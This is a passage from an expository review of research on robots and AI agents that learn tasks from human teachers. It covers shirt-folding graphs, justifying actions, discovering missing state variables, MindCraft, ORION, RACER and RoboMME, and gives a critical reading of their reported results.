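P_state measures how regularly the two changes follow each other. P_label is the share of times they occurred together that the teacher had a phrase for, such as "fold the two sleeves". Setting λ to 0.5 favors steps that people talk about, while setting it to 0 takes into account only how the shirt changes. The probabilities at the Or-nodes come from counting how often people used each alternative.

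One learned graph had two nodes near the top that were both labeled "fold the t-shirt" but referred to different changes in the shirt. A robot that stored only the words would have confused the two.

The team trained the system on 36 demonstrations at a time and had it name the steps in the other nine. For steps made up of several changes, the version that used language had an F-score of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for the version that considered only the shirt. The F-score combines the share of the system's names that were correct with the share of the steps that it found. The gain came mostly from finding more steps (65 percent, up from 38). This is partly a result of the test's design, because the test scores names and a system that prefers steps with names will have more of them to offer. For single changes, the two versions did equally well.

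The graph also helped correct for poor vision. The shirt went through 18 distinct shapes, but the software typically distinguished more than 30. When the system accepted only the best match for each shape, it scored 0.18, because the resulting sequence often fit no path through the graph. Considering the 20 best matches and choosing the sequence that fit the graph raised the score to 0.75.

The system learned from recordings after the lessons, and the robot never folded a shirt. The system also could not ask a teacher to repeat a step. Liu and colleagues hoped such requests would help when people's words and movements matched less neatly.

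### Giving reasons

A robot may name a step correctly and still leave its teacher unsure whether it has understood. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense Justification for Action Explanation*, studied what reasons an agent could give. They first asked 67 engineering students why they thought an action was happening in a video. About 75 percent of the answers cited smaller actions, such as cutting meat as a sign of cooking, and 28 percent cited an effect, such as a cucumber in small pieces. Many answers relied on looser associations, such as a woman wearing an apron.

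The team then used 853 images of ten actions, each with a list of facts about the scene ("the toothbrush is in the mouth"). Online workers marked the facts that justified the action. The system, a type of neural network called a conditional variational autoencoder, gives each fact a hidden switch that is on if the fact counts as evidence. It predicts the action a by averaging over the possible settings z of these switches:

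p(a | R, E) = Σ p(a | z, R, E) p(z | R, E)

R stands for the relations between objects in the scene, and E stands for their attributes. The sum runs over all settings z, but in practice the system samples a few of them. Training also favors leaving most switches off, so that only a few facts count as reasons.

To test the reasons, the team showed people the system's top five facts without the image and asked them to choose the action from six options. In the "hard" condition, the wrong options were closer in meaning to the right one. The team counted a case as common ground if both the person and the system identified the right action. The comparison system used attention, a standard technique that learns how much weight to give each fact.

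| Method | Right action, system alone (%) | Common ground, easy (%) | Common ground, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 78.9 | 66.5 | 57.6 |
| Hidden switches | 83.5 | 77.6 | 71.8 |
| Hidden switches, trained on workers' choices | 87.1 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| Facts chosen by workers | 91.8 | 88.8 | 84.1 |

In one case, the attention system correctly recognized brushing, but its evidence was that the baby had a mouth, a hand, eyeballs, fingers and a nose. The person guessed "skin". The system with switches included the toothbrush in its evidence, and the person guessed correctly.

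This measure of common ground is weaker than the usual definition, because neither side finds out what the other concluded. The system also selects its reasons after it selects an action, so they may not be why it chose that action. A teacher who corrects a bad reason might therefore not fix the cause of an error. The facts came from human annotators. Yang and colleagues noted that the best software of the time recovered only about 20 percent of the relations in an image, so a robot relying on its own camera would have missed most of the evidence.

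## Teaching agents built on pretrained models, 2018 to 2026

The robots in the previous two sections depended on things their designers had fixed in advance, such as the list of fluents and the program that played the teacher. *Language to Action* describes the problems this left unsolved. The 2017 question-asking policy had been used only with a simulated teacher, and nobody knew how to make it work with real people across different tasks. Teachers need to know what the robot can and can't do to teach it at the right level, so the robot has to explain its decisions to them. It also has to keep track of what the teacher knows, believes and intends. Finally, the robot lacks physical common sense.

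The paper criticized networks that map instructions and images directly to actions for needing large amounts of training data and for giving the teacher no explanation when an action fails. Such networks have since become common.

The first objection applies differently to pretrained models. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, images or robot data before anyone gives them a particular task, so a household no longer has to supply all the data, though how much it still has to supply is a separate question.

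### Adding to the list of fluents

A robot can't learn a goal state it can't express. In *Interactive Learning of State Representation through Natural Language Instruction and Explanation*, Gao, She and Chai (2017) proposed a way for the robot to notice that a fluent is missing.

In one example, a teacher guides a robot through heating water. The robot has no fluent for temperature, and in its model, pressing the oven button only switches the oven on. The teacher has it move a cup of water to the oven, turn the oven on and off, and move the cup to the table. The robot then uses its planner to find a way to get from the first scene to the last. Because the robot doesn't represent the water getting hot, the plan leaves out the oven.

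This mismatch is the clue. The robot tells the teacher that it could have reached the same goal without the extra steps, and asks what they are for. The teacher answers that they make the water hot. With two yes/no questions, the robot establishes that pressing the button causes the change and that the water has to be in the oven first. It adds the new fluent to its list and a new effect to the action:

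press oven button: if in(x, oven), then temperature(x, high)

Gao and colleagues reported no experiments. They acknowledged that the robot would still have to learn to detect the new fluent, and were looking into collecting training examples from the web. Temperature would be hard to learn this way, since warm and cold water look much alike in photographs.

### Knowing what the partner is doing

In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) studied how people keep track of each other while working together in the video game Minecraft. Pairs of players had to produce a certain material by mining and combining blocks. Each player typically saw only part of the recipe and had tools for only some of the blocks, so they had to consult each other by text chat. In a pilot of 32 games, pairs exchanged an average of 10 messages when they shared the full recipe and all the tools, and 28 when they shared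 neither.

Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered paired questions. For example, one player reported what they were making while the other reported what they thought their partner was making. The researchers counted matching answers as common ground. The full data set covers 100 games played by 29 people.

The players agreed about 80 percent of the time on which materials they had already made, which they could often see for themselves. Agreement on what the partner was making at that moment rose from about 12 percent at the start to over 60 percent by the end. Part of this rise may have occurred because there was less left to make towards the end. But the players had also exchanged fewer messages before the questions they disagreed on, which suggests that talking helped.

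The team then trained neural networks to answer in place of one player, using that player's video, the chat and that player's part of the recipe. The network that did best on questions about completed materials used only the video. The networks' agreement on the partner's current task stayed low throughout the game, while agreement between people rose. These networks could only watch and read, and Bara and colleagues point out that an agent could ask its partner. A follow-up, *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023), used the same platform to study how partners work out a complete plan by talking.

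### Asking the way

In *Think, Act, and Ask* (2023), Dai, Peng and colleagues built ORION, a robot system that searches for personal objects, such as "Alice's computer", in an unfamiliar home and can ask the user questions. OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 controls the robot by generating text that reasons about the task at each step, then choosing whether to search a room, look for an object in the camera image, consult a map or talk to the user.

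The main test used 117 objects in ten simulated homes. A second language model, GPT-3.5, played the user and had access to the right answers. The experimenters varied what its replies could contain.

| What the replies contained | Right object found (%) |
|---|---|
| No replies | 28.2 |
| Only yes or no | 54.2 |
| What the robot had found instead | 59.0 |
| A description of the object | 63.7 |
| Something that stands near it | 69.5 |
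| A rough route | 80.3 |
| All of these | 83.8 |

Giving the robot a rough route raised its success rate by 52 points, but a yes or no alone produced half of that gain. The robot could talk to the user up to five times per object, so every "no" gave it another guess. Replies also allowed extra guesses in the test on a real robot, which looked for 20 objects in one room. Its success rate rose from 37.5 percent without replies to between 67.5 and 72.5 percent with them, but that test had no yes/no condition to separate the effect of the replies' content from that of the extra guesses.

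ORION also deals with part of the problem of missing fluents. If the user confirms that a desk is Alice's, the robot encodes the phrase "Alice's desk" with a pretrained model that matches text to images, and attaches the encoding to that spot on its map. Nobody has to list "belongs to Alice" beforehand. This works for names and descriptions, but the robot doesn't learn what an action will change, which it does learn from the conversation about the oven.

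At first the memory made little difference because the robot never had to find the same object twice. When the experimenters reran the whole test with the memories from the first round, a modest form of interactive task learning, the success rate rose from 83.8 to 91.5 percent.

ORION still relied heavily on the user. Dai and colleagues also scored success per exchange, so finding an object after two exchanges counts half as much as finding it after one. With rough routes, ORION scored 52.8 on this measure, while people steering the robot remotely scored 86.9. Because the experiment varied the answers rather than the questions, it gives little guidance on what a robot should ask. The navigation agent in *Ask to Evolve* (2026) decides when and what to ask, but in simulation its guide is again an AI model, which has the reference route. Real people get tired, misremember where things are and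 give bad directions, most of which such simulations leave out.

### Comments and corrections

In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) studied a teacher's comments on the learner's last step ("You seem to be heading away from the right route") and advice on the next one. They used four simulated environments: two grid worlds, a text game about household chores and a robot arm.

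The agents learned from recordings of imperfect attempts. At each step, a program that knew the best action supplied the comment and the advice, and in some versions GPT-4 reworded them in many ways. Agents trained without language scored 37.95 percent on average. Agents trained with comments and advice averaged 47.81 percent when the wording was fixed and 57.95 percent when it varied.

GPT-4 also played the teacher during the test and knew the best action, so some of the 20-point gain comes from agents being told what to do. A further test with a silent teacher is a better measure of what the agents had learned. In that test, agents trained with varied language did about as well as those trained without any language, and better in some environments. Training with the comments seems to have had some lasting effect, but much of the benefit depends on the teacher continuing to comment.

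The team also gave agents 5, 10 or 20 examples of a new task, such as heating an object when they had only cleaned and moved things before. Agents that had trained on both comments and advice did about as well after 5 or 10 examples as the others did after 20. A household could supply that many examples, but not the 1,000 to 20,000 recordings per environment used in the earlier training.

### Explaining what went wrong

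In *RACER*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to describe its mistakes and recover from them. Most robots that learn by imitation see only successful demonstrations, so they don't learn how to recover from mistakes. The team created mistakes by taking 2,250 simulated demonstrations of 18 tasks and shifting the arm at critical moments, such as just before a grasp. They used the original movement as the correction. GPT-4-turbo then described each step, for example that the arm had gone too far to the right and should move slightly left before lining up with the object.

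RACER uses this data to train two networks. A supervisor, built on a pretrained vision-language model, evaluates the scene and the result of the last step, then generates the next instruction. An actor turns the instruction into a movement. Together they completed 70.2 percent of attempts, compared with 62.9 percent for RVT, the model the actor is based on.

When people could overrule the supervisor with their own instructions, the average success rate rose to 80.1 percent. They overruled it in 24 percent of the steps, often with short, simple commands. The gains varied widely by task. Success at stacking blocks rose from 15.2 to 60.0 percent, but success at placing cups stayed at 6.4 percent, presumably because the arm lacked a skill that instructions could not supply.

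This partly answers the second objection of 2018, since a network can describe its mistake in words and a person can intervene in words too. But the supervisor and the actor are separate networks, so the supervisor's description of where the arm went wrong may be correct without reflecting why the actor sent it there. The team also trained the supervisor only on mistakes that one or two corrections could undo, leaving out accidents such as knocking an object over. They measured whether the arm succeeded but didn't test whether the explanations helped a teacher.

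The corrections also changed only the attempt in progress. The networks did not learn from them, so the person would have to step in again next time. Other groups had built systems that do learn from such remarks, including OLAF, which has GPT-4 relabel the robot's wrong actions according to what the user said. Dai and colleagues wanted to spare people the work of watching the robot and collecting new data. That is a reasonable aim for a product, but it gives up much of what makes teaching worthwhile.

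After training in simulation, RACER learned four tasks on a real arm from fairly few demonstrations, 15 per task, which people gave by moving the arm by hand. It succeeded in 72.5 percent of 40 trials, compared with 32.5 percent without the simulated training. A version whose instructions left out the analysis of failures succeeded in 62.5 percent, a difference of only four trials from the full version.

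### Copying a demonstration

RACER uses a sentence as an intermediate step between the camera image and the movement. A vision-language-action model can map images and an instruction directly to movements. This is the direct mapping that the 2018 paper argued against, with pretraining added. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *RoboMME* on tasks that require memory. All their variants build on π0.5, a pretrained model from the company Physical Intelligence.

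The benchmark has 16 tasks for a simulated arm, with 100 training demonstrations each. Some involve counting, or remembering which container hides a cube. In four tasks, the robot has to copy what it sees in a video. The team gave π0.5 different kinds of memory. One variant received a selection of past images. Another received a sentence naming the next step and where in the image to carry it out. A second pretrained model, Qwen3-VL, wrote these sentences after the team trained it on the benchmark's step descriptions. For comparison, the team also gave π0.5 the correct sentences from the simulator. The table shows success rates in percent.

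| Task | No memory | Past images | Sentences from the model | Correct sentences | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cube the way the video shows | 26.0 | 77.8 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| Insert a peg the same way | 1.6 | 7.6 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 98.0 |
| Trace a pattern of straight lines | 2.9 | 53.6 | 6.7 | 97.0 | 84.0 |
| Trace a route around sticks | 4.7 | 66.7 | 6.0 | 55.6 | 86.0 |
| All 16 tasks | 17.9 | 44.5 | 32.7 | 84.1 | 90.5 |

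The people only chose each next step from a list, and a flawless planner carried it out, so their scores say nothing about dexterity.

The results with correct sentences are the best argument here for explicit task knowledge. With the right description of each step, the robot succeeded almost twice as often as the best variant without that help. A teacher can also read and correct a sentence, which is impossible with stored image features. But the models often wrote the wrong sentence, and even the right one helped little with inserting a peg, because the difficulty lies in the movement.

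On a real arm, the variant with past images succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, the variant with sentences in 19, and plain π0.5 in 4. Sentences worked better for counting out fruit (9 of 10 trials, compared with 6 for images), while images worked better for drawing a pattern the robot had watched (8 of 10, compared with 2 for sentences). Dai and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of memory complement each other and that future systems should combine them.

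The robot had already practiced each kind of task 100 times, and the video only showed it which version to perform, so it was not learning a new task from a single demonstration. The real arm needed 350 demonstrations for four tasks. Few owners would provide that many, so the objection about data still applies to this kind of model. RACER used a more manageable 15 per task. In simulation, it also completed 47 percent of attempts at four tasks that were not in its training data, compared with 16 percent for RVT. These tasks were simple, such as closing a drawer or picking up a cup, and similar to ones it had practiced.

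### Physical common sense

The designers of these systems no longer write down what every action does. RACER has no list of preconditions and effects, and its networks learned what they needed from demonstrations and pretraining. The group had expected that text would not supply knowledge of physical causality. That expectation now matters less in practice, but it remains unsettled because none of these experiments tests a pretrained model on the questions the group once asked online workers, such as what happens to a cucumber when someone slices it.

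Pretrained models sometimes needed extra information or training. When GPT-4-turbo described the robot arm's mistakes for RACER, the team gave it the objects' true positions, the type of failure and a ready-made description of the arm's movement, because language models tend to invent details when given only raw numbers. In *RoboMME*, the team tried using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, to write the sentences that guided the arm, without any special training. The arm succeeded in 23.3 percent of attempts, or 11.6 percent when the sentences had to include image coordinates. With the much smaller Qwen model, which had been trained on the benchmark, it succeeded in 29.0 percent of attempts without coordinates and 32.7 percent with them.

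Dai and colleagues attributed Gemini's poor result to unfamiliar images, which led it to name the wrong things. A model can correctly predict that lifting a container reveals the cube under it and still lose track of which container that is. Together with the group's 2016 finding that word statistics could predict what a verb changes, this suggests that the knowledge is available in text and that connecting it to what the camera shows is harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

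Chai has kept stressing that connection. In the abstract of a 2024 talk at Stanford, Chai welcomed the opportunities that large pretrained models create for agents that perceive, act and learn, and singled out the two kinds of grounding, in language and in communication, as important for learning and collaboration. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Language Learning through Social and Embodied Experience*, Chai still lists physical causality as a way to learn what verbs mean, alongside evidence that corrective feedback speeds up language learning. Chai also says the talk will discuss how symbol grounding emerges in large language models, a topic the 2018 paper did not raise.
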